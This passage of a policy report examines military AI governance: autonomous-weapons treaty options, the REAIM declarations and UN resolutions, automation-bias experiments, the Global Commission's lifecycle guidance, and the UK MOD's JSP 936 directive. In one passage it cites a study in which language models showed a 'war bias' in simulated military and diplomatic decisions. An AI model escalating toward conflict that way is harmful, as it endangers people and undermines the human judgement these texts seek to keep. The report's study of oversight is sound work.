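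Still, the alternative to an outside treaty is the CCW, where the main producers have not accepted a binding rule in 13 years of talks. Other states matter too. Stop Killer Robots notes that some of the states behind the joint working paper have a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. If France, Germany, Italy and Sweden joined a treaty, it would bind several large arms industries, and foreign companies would have to design weapons within its limits to sell to those countries. If those four stayed out because the United States did, the treaty would mostly bind states that have no such weapons. NATO membership need not keep them out, since the cluster-munition treaty lets its parties fight alongside allies that have not joined.

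There is also a trade-off between a strong text and wide support. In 2025 Austria warned the Group that a poor definition, adopted only to reach consensus, could damage the subject "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the Group could have both quality and consensus. Delegations have since cut predictability and traceability from the elements, which lends some support to Austria's warning. States negotiating outside the Group could restore both and add the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, but each addition would make the large producers less likely to join.

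Campaigners were already calling for a process outside the CCW in 2021, and World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* argued that the failure in Geneva had cleared the way for one. Five years later, most supporters are still working through the CCW. The Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if there is no agreement in November, and he called this a risk.

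The two approaches could be combined, as they were for the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty at a UN conference. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week, and China, a major arms exporter, joined in 2020. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise spend 2027 and 2028 negotiating a text in Geneva with the countries that produce them, then take it to the General Assembly if one of those countries blocks it. The weakness of this plan is that opponents also remember 2013 and could keep the text from being finished.

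## Declarations on military AI as a whole

In 2023 states began to write declarations on military AI as a whole, partly because a decision-support system can shape an attack that a person formally approves. For example, software may pass over thousands of buildings and label one house an enemy command post before an officer sees it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover this use, since the officer approves the strike herself. The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM produced in Seoul in 2024, lists decision-support systems beside AI-enabled weapons among the uses that deserve "particular policy attention".

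### How software proposes a target

Armed forces keep most details of their targeting programs secret, but a typical one would work roughly like this:

1. It gathers drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and older reports, and lines them up by time and place.
2. Trained models look for objects and patterns in the data, such as an antenna on a roof or a phone that has moved between known military sites.
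3. The program links observations that seem to concern the same building or person.
4. It scores each candidate against a profile of, say, a command post, and drops those that score below a threshold.
5. It ranks the rest, perhaps adds a suggested weapon and an estimate of civilian harm, and shows the list to the officer.

People make choices at nearly every step, but they may have made them months earlier and far from the operations room. An engineer picked the training data, an analyst wrote the profile, and somebody set the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the list longer and adds mistakes, though each entry may look just as convincing on the screen. The officer can reject a proposal, but she can't easily tell that the phone it relies on changed hands last week, or that the software dropped a better target.

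The number of targets a program proposes also affects how long the person reviewing them can spend on each. In a ten-hour shift, she has ten minutes for each of 60 proposals but only two minutes for each of 300, and her legal duties are the same in both cases. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used such a program, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026.

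### Experiments on automation bias

A human operator's approval is a safeguard only if the operator would refuse when the software is wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this on over 500 people who controlled a simulated armed drone. Participants saw eight images for less than a second each, marked as friend or enemy. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to identify it as friend or enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot gave an opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their answer.

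When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their answers. About 70% of their first answers were right, but only about 50% of their final answers were, which is no better than chance.

The participants weren't soldiers and had only a brief memory to go on, so it was fairly reasonable to listen to another witness. But they had no evidence that this witness was reliable. The officer has more to work with, since she can look for a second source and may know how often her software is wrong.

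However, people do not always use a second source when they have one. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that occasionally failed. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one, even though both groups could see the event on their gauges.

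*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a follow-up by Skitka and colleagues, found that people taught about automation bias were less likely to obey a wrong instruction from the aid, but no better at catching what it had missed. Two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone, so a second officer at the same screen may add little.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse. The experiment did not use real targeting software or test experienced officers in combat, so its results can't establish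 how often officers would make these errors in an operations room.

### Six texts since 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits. The first, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced the Call to Action. At the same summit, the United States announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published a revised version that November. The Netherlands and South Korea also wrote the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

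| Text | How it is built | Support |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Shared concerns, then invitations to states and others | 58 states, including China and the United States |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | Ten measures that states "should" put in place | 58 states by November 2024, including the United States but not China |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 20 paragraphs in three parts: effects on peace, implementation, future governance | 63 states, including the United States but not China |
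| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Encouragement to cooperate, and a request for a UN report | 165 for, 2 against, 6 abstaining (First Committee) |
| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | A follow-up, with three days of talks in Geneva | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining (full Assembly) |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Background, then recommendations in four groups | 35 states at the summit, 45 by July 2026, without China or the United States |

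The Call to Action mainly put military AI on the agenda. It warned that armed forces may be at a disadvantage if they adopt AI too late, and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it too early, without enough testing. It invited governments to write national strategies but said little about what those should contain.

The Political Declaration is more practical. It says that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, that each system should have a well-defined purpose, and that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Defence personnel should also be able to audit the methods and data behind a system. The declaration calls for training against automation bias, though the experiments suggest that training is only a partial remedy. The revised version dropped the first version's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

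The Blueprint came later and has more signatories, but its requests are less specific. Most of its 20 paragraphs open with verbs such as "affirm", "recognize" and "stress". Three open with "commit", and in each the commitment is to further dialogue or cooperation. It does say that relevant personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" a system's output. Trust by itself is an odd thing to ask for, since participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study trusted a robot that gave random answers. The officer needs to know when her software is likely to be wrong.

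The resolutions deal more with the UN's own work than with what armies do. According to the UN's summary of the draft of resolution 79/239, the Assembly called on states to give developing countries voluntary help, and asked the Secretary-General to include a list of existing and proposed norms in his report on governments' views. In resolution 80/58, it arranged for states to discuss that report.

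### What the Pathways asks for

The Pathways is meant to put the two earlier REAIM texts into practice. It opens with seven paragraphs of background, then gives its recommendations in four groups.

The first group covers law and general practice. It calls for compliance with international law, including human rights law, and for attention to responsible use from the earliest planning stage. States and individuals are to remain accountable, including for what they fail to do. The paragraph on decision-support software, also in this group, lists training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how much people are involved. Another paragraph warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

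The second group, on national steps, contains the most specific requests. The third, on international steps, asks governments to share information and help one another build expertise. The last, on industry, academia and civil society, invites companies to deal with the design of screens and controls early.

The wording decides how much each request demands.

| Request | Operative wording |
|---|---|
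| Assess legal, humanitarian and operational risks before use, and update the assessment | "Consider" |
| Test systems and tie each one to the uses it passed tests for | "Promote" |
| Train operators and commanders, with time to get to know a system before operations | "Ensure" |
| Keep audit trails and report incidents | "Maintain" |
| Name a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer | "Encourage" |
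| Share review methods with other states | "where consistent with national security" |

A defence ministry could meet the first request by discussing risk assessments and then deciding not to do them. The word "encourage" is nearly as weak, but appointing one official would cost little and give other governments a point of contact.

"Ensure" and "maintain" are firmer verbs, and they apply to two useful measures. A period of familiarisation would let the officer find out where the software tends to fail, which a lecture on automation bias can't teach her. An audit trail would help an investigator afterwards. But REAIM introduces the whole list with an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable", so even the firm verbs create no commitment. It also doesn't say who outside the armed forces may read the records. In terms of the five levels of adoption, a state that did everything on the list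 would have good internal procedures and the evidence needed for an outside check, but no outside check would have taken place.

### Who signed in 2026 and who stayed out

By 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 states at the summit had endorsed the Pathways, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Three weeks later, Harjani and Liu counted 40 endorsements in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and by July a Spanish government page, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), listed 45. Later endorsements thus closed some of the gap with the Blueprint's 63, but most of it remained.

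Of those 45 states, 31 are European (counting Türkiye, Georgia and Armenia), four are African and three are Latin American. Ukraine signed while at war. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only signatories with nuclear weapons.

According to the Reuters report, several people at the summit said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments reluctant to sign joint texts. That could explain why Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend on American protection against Russia, did not sign. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed.

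The United States endorsed both earlier REAIM texts but not the Pathways, and its reasons are not entirely clear. Its objection to UN control over AI does not obviously apply, because REAIM is not a UN process. The content of the Pathways may explain the decision better. The document notes resolution 80/58, which the United States had voted against two months earlier, and applies human rights law to military AI, which the American delegate had called irrelevant to the subject. Both points would have made an endorsement awkward, though the previous administration endorsed the Blueprint, which contains the same human rights language.

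China, by contrast, endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint, according to Harjani and Liu, so the Pathways was the first REAIM text that neither power endorsed. The Reuters report does not count China as a supporter of the 2023 text either, but it treats the first two summits together and seems to have conflated them. China gave no public reason in February that clearly explained why it did not endorse the Pathways. It has since supported work on military AI inside the UN, which suggests that part of its objection may be to REAIM as a forum.

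The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' problem as a "prisoner's dilemma". Each would be safer if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to keep them. This description fits some limits much better than others. A rule that officers must spend ten minutes on every proposal could put their side at a disadvantage if the enemy spends one. Tests and audit trails also take time and money, but an army gains from knowing whether its software works, whatever its enemy does. Most of the Pathways' measures are of this kind, so fear of unilateral restraint is a poor reason to reject it.

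### The American vote and the other objections

The change in the American vote attracted the most attention. The United States had not opposed the 2024 resolution, but it voted against the 2025 successor, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegate said the new text could lead to a global regime with "centralized control" over the technology and over American forces. He also said his country's military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI.

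Resolution 80/58 gives little reason for that fear. Its main new element was a three-day meeting that would produce a factual summary. The Secretariat estimated the total extra cost at about $78,000. The Dutch delegate promised a gradual approach without a "fixed endpoint". That could reassure a government worried about where the talks would lead, but it could also worry it more, because the sponsors had not ruled out binding rules.

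The First Committee voted separately on 14 paragraphs before passing the whole resolution, and the UN Transcripts record shows disagreement within the large majority. The operative paragraph that mentions human rights law received 144 votes in favour, one against and 12 abstentions, while the full resolution received 163 votes in favour. India supported the resolution but said it accepts no human rights obligations in armed conflict, which it considers to be governed by humanitarian law. Iran abstained and considered it premature to call existing international law fully applicable to AI.

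Mexico voted in favour but objected to the word "responsible". It thought the sponsors had defined the word before other states had a chance to agree on its meaning. It also saw an imbalance between countries that already use military AI and those that don't, and suspected that small groups of like-minded states were setting standards for everyone. Russia made the same complaint more harshly, calling the approach "exclusively Western".

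The sponsors also faced opposite demands about risk. Egypt wanted stronger language on human control and did not want AI's opportunities treated as equal to its dangers. Russia thought the text already exaggerated the dangers and argued that AI can reduce errors in weapons. The sponsors therefore probably had to keep the wording vague to win 163 votes.

### Geneva in June and New York in the autumn

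The meeting took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Delegates from the Netherlands and South Korea opened it, according to the agenda from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026). The United States did not attend.

Many participants said that faster targeting leaves less time for judgement and makes errors more likely to kill civilians. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which would forbid the officer's software, to voluntary exchanges of information, which would not restrict it. A pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill fell in between. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the meeting reached no consensus, though Klare reports broad agreement that more talks would be useful.

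The dispute over human rights law continued. Privacy International's *statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that this law already binds states throughout the lifecycle of an AI system, in peace and in war. This matters for decision-support software because armed forces collect much of their data before fighting starts, when humanitarian law mostly doesn't apply.

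In 2025 Russia predicted that such a meeting would only repeat known positions, and on substance it was largely right. But Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the Geneva talks could become a permanent forum that includes every state and brings the scattered initiatives together. They expect this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to write norms jointly.

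South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to use the following months to prepare next steps for the General Assembly. By early November 2026 the UN had adopted a third Dutch-Korean resolution, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). Given the date, this was probably the First Committee's vote, and the full Assembly had yet to vote. The announcement lists "structured dialogue" among its keywords, so the sponsors may be trying to make the talks more regular.

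China moved closer that month to the Netherlands, one of the sponsors. After their foreign ministers met in Beijing, the two countries issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to the Arabic-language news site Elbalad, which relays the South China Morning Post. The statement shows that China is willing to discuss military AI despite its absence from the Pathways, but it commits China to even less than the Pathways would have.

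### Whether vague texts are worth having

Critics say the declarations are vague, the most important military powers are missing, and support is falling. All three criticisms are true of the Pathways. A text that required risk assessments, instead of asking states to consider them, would be less vague but would probably lose more signatures. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies.

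Harjani and Liu see the fall in support as a warning but do not think REAIM has become irrelevant, since middle powers founded it and could keep it going without the United States or China. They note that the Pathways left out the Global Commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a network of experts, which would have cost money to sustain. The summit also ended without a host for a fourth summit. If there is one, they would like it to work on implementation instead of another document. That seems right, because the Pathways already contains more good practices than most signatories have shown they follow.

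One of the defenders' better arguments is that, between summits, the process gives officials from different countries a shared vocabulary, so that when two of them discuss "testing" or "the lifecycle" they mean roughly the same thing. Mexico's objection shows that the vocabulary isn't neutral, but the paragraph Mexico singled out for using "responsible" passed by 148 votes to 2, so most governments can accept the word.

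The other argument is that smaller states get help they could not easily organise themselves. UNIDIR ran five regional consultations in 2024 and five more in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, some of them partly online. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, reports that governments described new or revised national strategies and better practice in procurement and legal review. In each consultation, participants worked through an invented scenario, from buying AI systems to handling an incident. In the buying stage, they decided which checks to prioritise for electronic warfare tools, reconnaissance swarms and decision-support software. A ministry that has never bought such software could learn what to ask a supplier from this exercise.

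The consultations also raised concerns that the summits' hosts might have missed. Latin American participants extended the discussion to police, border security and organised crime, because those are the main security problems their governments face. Participants across regions said that uneven access to experts, data and infrastructure affects which rules a state can carry out. For example, an audit trail is of little use to a ministry that has no staff able to read it.

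Afina credits the regional dialogue with a "catalytic effect" on national policy. This is harder to establish, because the states reported their own progress, many would have written AI strategies anyway, and South Korea and Spain, which hosted two of the summits, paid for the study. Kenya and Pakistan each co-hosted a consultation in 2025 and then endorsed the Pathways, which is suggestive, but governments that offer to host are probably well disposed already.

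Many of the states consulted would rather hold these talks inside the UN than at separate summits. China now appears to agree, and a UN forum would also address Mexico's complaint about small groups of like-minded countries. Moving the work there may therefore bring in China and more of the developing world but keep out the United States, although staying with REAIM did not bring the United States in either.

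## The Global Commission's guidance on military AI

The governments behind the REAIM texts ask armed forces to test their AI systems, train the people who use them and keep records, but they mostly leave the methods to each defence ministry. *Responsible by Design*, a report of about 60 pages that GC REAIM published in September 2025, gives far more detail. It covers what a ministry should settle before it buys targeting software and how to dispose of the software years later. It is the fullest example of expert guidance on military AI, so it matters whether anyone could tell if a ministry had followed it.

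### Who wrote it and who commented

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Commission at the 2023 summit in The Hague. Its chair, Byung-se Yun, is a former South Korean foreign minister. The 17 commissioners include Kenneth Payne, who ran the simulated nuclear crises, and Michael Horowitz, who studied how people use AI advice to identify aircraft. Some of the Commission's 31 advisers wrote policy notes for it. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, served as its secretariat.

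Outsiders commented on drafts in two rounds, in February and March 2025 and in July and August. They included ten foreign and defence ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom, so the Commission heard from people who buy and use these systems. But three of these six countries have hosted a REAIM summit, and the list of commenters includes no ministry from the United States, China, Russia or Israel. It also includes no companies, although part of the guidance is for industry.

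GC REAIM discloses that the British foreign ministry, which commented on the drafts, also paid for the policy notes. The experts chose their own topics. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote a foreword to the report, but the chair and commissioners state that the report's content is their own independent judgement.

The ministries' influence on the text is hard to judge because the Commission names those who commented but doesn't say what they asked for. It assures readers several times that armed forces already keep similar records or run similar assessments for other equipment, which may be a reply to complaints from defence ministries. But it also found little evidence that using AI to identify targets in war reduces civilian harm, and it reports repeated failures to comply with the law. A ministry buying such software would probably have preferred to leave out both points. The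 Commission's judgements therefore seem independent, but its reviewers came mostly from governments that already supported the project.

### From three principles to advice for commanders

The Commission's central idea is "responsibility by design", which means that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage, and into the institutions that use it. The Commission sets out its advice in four layers that deliberately overlap.

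The most general layer has three guiding principles. Everyone who develops or uses military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. They must follow structured design and testing processes that keep people responsible. Institutions must also give the people involved the training and tools to make informed decisions.

Five core recommendations follow:

- Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law.
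- Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout the lifecycle, backed by training and testing.
- Set up a permanent dialogue among states, companies and civil society.
- Build a network of experts who can help states that lack expertise.

The 16 lifecycle recommendations set out the recommendation on national policies in more detail. The last layer gives separate advice to armed forces, policymakers and industry. For example, armed forces should document what a commander intends a system to do, update their rules of engagement to cover the system, and give operators a secure channel for reporting misuse. Policymakers should publish national strategies and testing standards, and could later work towards a framework convention.

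One principle fits poorly with the rest. It requires engineers to build systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Elsewhere the Commission says that everyone involved in a system shares responsibility for it, and warns against leaving its flaws to end users who may be unable to fix them. An officer who approves a strike is responsible for her decision, but she did not choose the training data or set the threshold at which the system proposes a strike. A ministry that quoted only this principle could blame her for both.

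The Commission also suggests where to start, rating 12 military activities on how much they differ from civilian ones, whether a failure could kill, how much they depend on machine learning, and how easily a fault could spread to other systems. Command, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations rank highest. Medicine gets a lower priority, despite a "high" rating for danger to life, because civilian hospitals use similar software. That is reasonable only if civilian rules work well and cover field hospitals. The ratings come from the Commission's own discussions, not from accident data.

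### Nine stages and five continuing activities

GC REAIM takes its nine lifecycle stages from the IEEE Standards Association's white paper. The first stage, before development, is deciding what a system is for. The next four are research and development, procurement, testing, and user training. Political leaders and top commanders then learn what the system can do and how it may fail, operational commanders decide when to use it, and tactical units use it. The last stage is deciding whether to keep, change or retire it. The Commission accepts that stages may overlap or come in a different order.

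Five activities continue through all nine stages:

- Evaluate legal, ethical, regulatory and policy requirements.
- Record who is responsible, and pass on what each team has learned.
- Consider the people who will use the system, including their training.
- Test, monitor, update and maintain it.
- Assess the risks.

A ministry that treated these as stages could consider them finished too early. For example, the Commission wants legal audits to continue after deployment, partly because both the software and the law may change.

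The Commission's most concrete request is for an audit trail, which should log the points at which people intervene, the model's settings, the data used to train and validate it, software patches, the context of use and the system's outputs. The Commission also discusses model cards and datasheets, short documents that civilian developers use to describe a model's limits and where its data came from. It considers them insufficient for armed forces because enemies will try to deceive the system and much of the information is secret. A commander in a hurry also needs someone at hand to explain the documents.

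### Four design techniques

An audit trail mostly helps after a mistake. The Commission also describes four techniques designers could use to keep people in charge of important decisions.

Moral task allocation divides work between people and machines so that people make the morally significant decisions. People set goals beforehand instead of dictating each action. This could work well for planning supply routes. But if an officer tells a targeting program to find command posts, the program's scoring determines whether a particular house counts as one, unless the designers reserve that decision for a person.

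The idea of fixed operating limits, which the Commission calls "enveloping", comes from aviation safety. Some aircraft computers stop a pilot from banking or climbing too steeply, and a targeting program could likewise exclude any building within 200 metres of a hospital from the targets it proposes. This works if the hospital is on the program's map, but fixed limits work less well for proportionality because nobody can express "excessive" civilian harm as a fixed distance.

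Another technique gives operators grounds to contest an output by showing them what philosophers call defeaters, which are reasons to give up a belief. Drone video of children playing outside would count against the claim that the house is a command post, while a note that the phone signal is six hours old would weaken the evidence for it. This is a promising remedy for automation bias because the officer sees a reason for doubt beside the proposal. However, the program can't alert her to an undetected gap in its data. The Commission also supports contestability only "when operationally viable", and an army could decide that it isn't viable under time pressure, when people are most likely to accept an output unchecked.

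Hard-choice flags mark cases in which no option is clearly better, so that a person decides them. If destroying a command post would protect a battalion but would probably kill a family next door, the program would flag the case and leave the decision to the officer. But if five of 60 proposals are flagged, she may treat the other 55 as easy, although the law requires her judgement on every one.

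The Commission gives no test results for these techniques and doesn't require anyone to use them.

### A targeting tool from planning to retirement

Suppose an army wants software that proposes enemy command posts as targets. The table follows this invented tool through the nine stages. The second column lists the Commission's requests, and the records are examples of what would meet them. The last two columns are also invented, because the Commission names no signing officer for any stage and asks armed forces to map the roles themselves.

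| Stage | What the Commission asks for | Record | Who might sign | What might stop the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | Define purpose, limits and reasons for use | Requirements and legal plan | Head of planning | Planners can't say which targets it may propose |
| Research and development | Check data, build, test and review legality | Datasheet, design log, legal review | Chief engineer and legal adviser | The data come from a very different war |
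| Procurement | Check that the system and its data meet the need | Contract and test results | Head of procurement | The supplier refuses access to the logs |
| Testing | Verify that it performs its intended function | Test report | Test director outside the project | Errors exceed a limit set beforehand |
| Training and human-system integration | Train users and test how they work with it | Training and exercise results | Head of training | Officers approve planted errors |
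| Political and strategic considerations | Make sure leaders understand possible failures | Briefing and authorisation | Defence minister | The minister rejects the remaining risk |
| Operational command | Decide on use, monitor performance and review updates | Conditions of use, update log | Operational commander | Accuracy falls as the enemy adapts |
| Tactical use | Make sure units know its limits and monitor it | Log of proposals and decisions, incident reports | Unit commander | The log fails, or officers can't check proposals in time |
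| Review, reuse or retirement | Review performance, then keep, change or retire it | Review and disposal record | Officer in charge of the system | Nobody can explain repeated errors |

The Commission wants legal and ethical experts involved during planning. A project is easiest to stop then, before the army has paid for anything or promised the tool to a commander. If the experts join only at the legal review, the engineers may already have built the tool around a profile of a command post that also fits a school with a radio mast.

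Testing the tool is difficult. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its proposals are wrong, the army would need about 300 test proposals without an error, because a tool that was wrong 1% of the time would still pass such a test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Somebody must know what the building in each proposal really was. The test cases also have to resemble the places where the army will use the tool, and one of the Commission's policy notes distinguishes 75 contexts of military use, each with its own requirements.

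The Commission also asks for new checks after significant updates. If the army updated the tool every month and used new cases for each check, it would need 3,600 verified cases a year. It could reuse old cases, but its engineers might then gradually tune the tool to those cases.

Trainers could plant errors to find out whether officers refuse a bad proposal. They could also test for anchoring, which the Commission describes as the tendency to stick to a first estimate after new evidence contradicts it. If the tool predicts two civilian deaths and the officer then sees a crowded courtyard, she may raise the figure too little. One possible remedy is to have her enter her own estimate before she sees the tool's.

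If the enemy starts hiding its command posts in ordinary apartments, the tool finds fewer of them and may begin to flag other apartments with similar radio equipment. The Commission tells commanders to watch for such drift and, after an unexpected output, to investigate whether the unit used the system properly and whether the system is still suitable. It doesn't specify how much drift is acceptable.

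The Commission wants procedures for wiping data from retired AI systems, but it also wants audit trails to serve as evidence when someone has to answer for a strike. It does not resolve the conflict between these aims or set a minimum period for keeping records. War crimes cases can begin decades after the event, so an army that wiped a system's records soon after retiring it could destroy the evidence.

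The Commission calls for "termination obligations" from the design stage onwards. A footnote traces the idea to the *Universal Guidelines for AI*, under which a system should be shut down once people can no longer meaningfully control it. That rule would not require shutting down a tool that stayed under control but was wrong too often. The army would have to set its own limit on errors for such a tool, preferably before anyone had seen the test results.

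### What an outsider could check

The Commission's recommendations differ in how easily outsiders can check whether they are followed. A journalist can find out whether a government has published a strategy, but not whether an officer had time to read a warning on her screen.

| Recommendation | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|
| Publish a national strategy and testing standards | The published texts |
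| Set up a permanent dialogue and an expert network | Public information |
| Map who is responsible at each stage | The map, which a state may keep secret |
| Keep audit trails and report incidents | Access to the files |
| Test AI as robustly as other safety-critical systems | Test methods and results for both |
| Give decision-makers "equivalent" confidence in AI | A definition of "equivalent" |

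Most of the recommendations that are easy to check fall under published policy, the second of the five levels of adoption. The levels that matter most to the officer are internal procedures and their use in operations, which an outsider can check only with the state's help.

GC REAIM's weakest standard asks states to invest enough in testing to give decision-makers confidence in AI "equivalent to that placed in comparable non-AI systems". Confidence is a poor measure of reliability, since people in an experiment gave up correct answers on the advice of a robot that was guessing. The standard also leaves unclear whether a targeting program should match human analysts' error rate or their number of errors. In a hypothetical example, analysts propose 20 targets a week and get two wrong, while the program proposes 100 and gets ten wrong. Both have an error rate of 10%, but the program makes five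 times as many wrong proposals. It would have to cut its error rate to 2% to make only two mistakes a week. A ministry could call either result equivalent, and it might not know how often its analysts are wrong.

The Commission could have asked each state to define its standard in advance and show the results to an independent body. The closest it comes to proposing an outside check is a self-assessment for armed forces, followed by peer review. The value of that process would depend on whether the reviewers could see test results and logs or only policy documents.

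The Commission also suggests a database of military AI capabilities and their risks. For weapons, an entry could describe the code, how the algorithm works and how it was tested. Armed forces are unlikely to share that much with one another, because describing how a system recognises targets would help an enemy deceive it. A shared list of failures without technical details seems more realistic, and the Commission also proposes a repository of incidents.

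### The weapons it doesn't try to ban

The Commission says its core recommendations distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI. But except for nuclear use, they leave most of these distinctions to states, which should translate legal and ethical principles into detailed rules. The Commission restates the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and on those that cause unnecessary suffering. It also notes growing support for a mix of prohibitions and regulations, and quotes a UN advisory body that wanted a red line against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. Yet the Commission doesn't recommend banning any particular weapon. Its recommendations don't include the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, or any ban on software that proposes people as targets.

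Disagreement among the commissioners is a likely reason the report leaves open whether to ban autonomous weapons. Two of them, Mary Ellen O'Connell and Stuart Russell, had each published an article calling for a ban, and the report cites both articles in its footnotes. If others disagreed, the report had to leave the question open to get the support of all 18. That made it easier to agree on testing and records, which are useful with or without a ban. But a lifecycle process cannot settle whether an army should build a weapon at all. A team could document every stage of a drone that hunts individual people, pass every test and still have built something the ICRC considers unacceptable.

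The evidence in the report is also uneven. The Commission rightly warns that claims about AI should not depend on what systems might "potentially do". Yet it treats as established that autonomous weapons have a "war bias", citing a study that tested language models in simulated military and diplomatic decisions, where they did not control weapons. The study may be a reason to keep chatbots away from crisis planning, but it provides little evidence about a drone that recognises tanks. A ministry that wanted to dismiss the recommendations could cite this weakness, although the case for audit trails and testing doesn't depend on the study.

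### What the 2026 summit took from the report

GC REAIM hoped that the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, would turn the Seoul Blueprint into a "Plan for Action". The summit's Pathways instead took note of GC REAIM's report and left out three of its five core recommendations, those on nuclear weapons, the permanent dialogue and the expert network.

The Commission's practical advice seems to have had more influence. The Commission and the Pathways both call on armed forces to "maintain" audit trails and incident reporting, and Spain, which hosted the summit, had commented on the Commission's drafts through two ministries. Some direct influence is therefore plausible, but the 2023 American declaration had already called for auditable systems, so the governments in A Coruña could have taken the idea from there.

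## How defence ministries turn principles into procedures

Audit trails, tests and legal advice exist only if someone in a defence ministry has the job of producing them, and someone must also have the power to stop a project. The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) has published its internal rules for this work in some detail, so it is a good example of how a ministry puts AI principles into practice.

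The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to most AI that the ministry develops or uses, including object recognition in surveillance, language models in personnel offices and software that proposes courses of action. An officer's targeting tool would clearly fall under it. Common office tools are exempt if the risk from their output is low. This exemption seems reasonable for a chatbot that drafts meeting agendas, but it is riskier for one that summarises intelligence reports, because someone may later base a strike option on a summary that looked harmless.

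### What British teams must do and what they should do

In 2022 the MOD adopted five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. JSP 936 turns them into instructions. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice that a team can leave out if the context doesn't allow it. For a targeting tool, the main instructions are these:

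| Step | Strength |
|---|---|
| Seek legal advice at the start and at later stages | Must |
| Test the tool in the full range of conditions it was designed for, and show that it behaves safely outside them | Must |
| Test old and new behaviour after an update | Must |
| Monitor performance in use | Must, "at an appropriate rate" |
| Withdraw a tool that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone reviews it | Must |
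| Identify other sources of information beside the tool's advice | Should |
| Have an expert check output that supports risky decisions | Should |
| Set up independent ethics assurance for large projects | Should |
| Consider access to data and algorithms in the contract | Should |

The directive only recommends a second source and an expert check, the two measures that would help the officer most in her ten minutes. A unit could skip both and still comply, but the law of war would require the officer to do what is feasible to verify the target.

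The MOD also doesn't require every team to complete the compulsory steps immediately. Its cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that can't yet comply must understand the risk and plan how it will comply.

The testing rules are the strongest part. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team checks the model using the verification data. The MOD accepts that engineers may be unable to explain an individual output, so it relies on evidence about the system's overall performance. The officer might therefore know how often the tool is wrong in similar cities without knowing why it marked this house.

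The MOD declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system performs its task, and nearly any concept could be made compliant with enough control built in. The ICRC disagrees and has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people.

### Who has to approve a project

Each use of AI is rated for ethical risk, from minor to critical, based on the severity and likelihood of possible harm. The part of the ministry that runs the project can approve minor and moderate cases. Major cases go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases to a minister.

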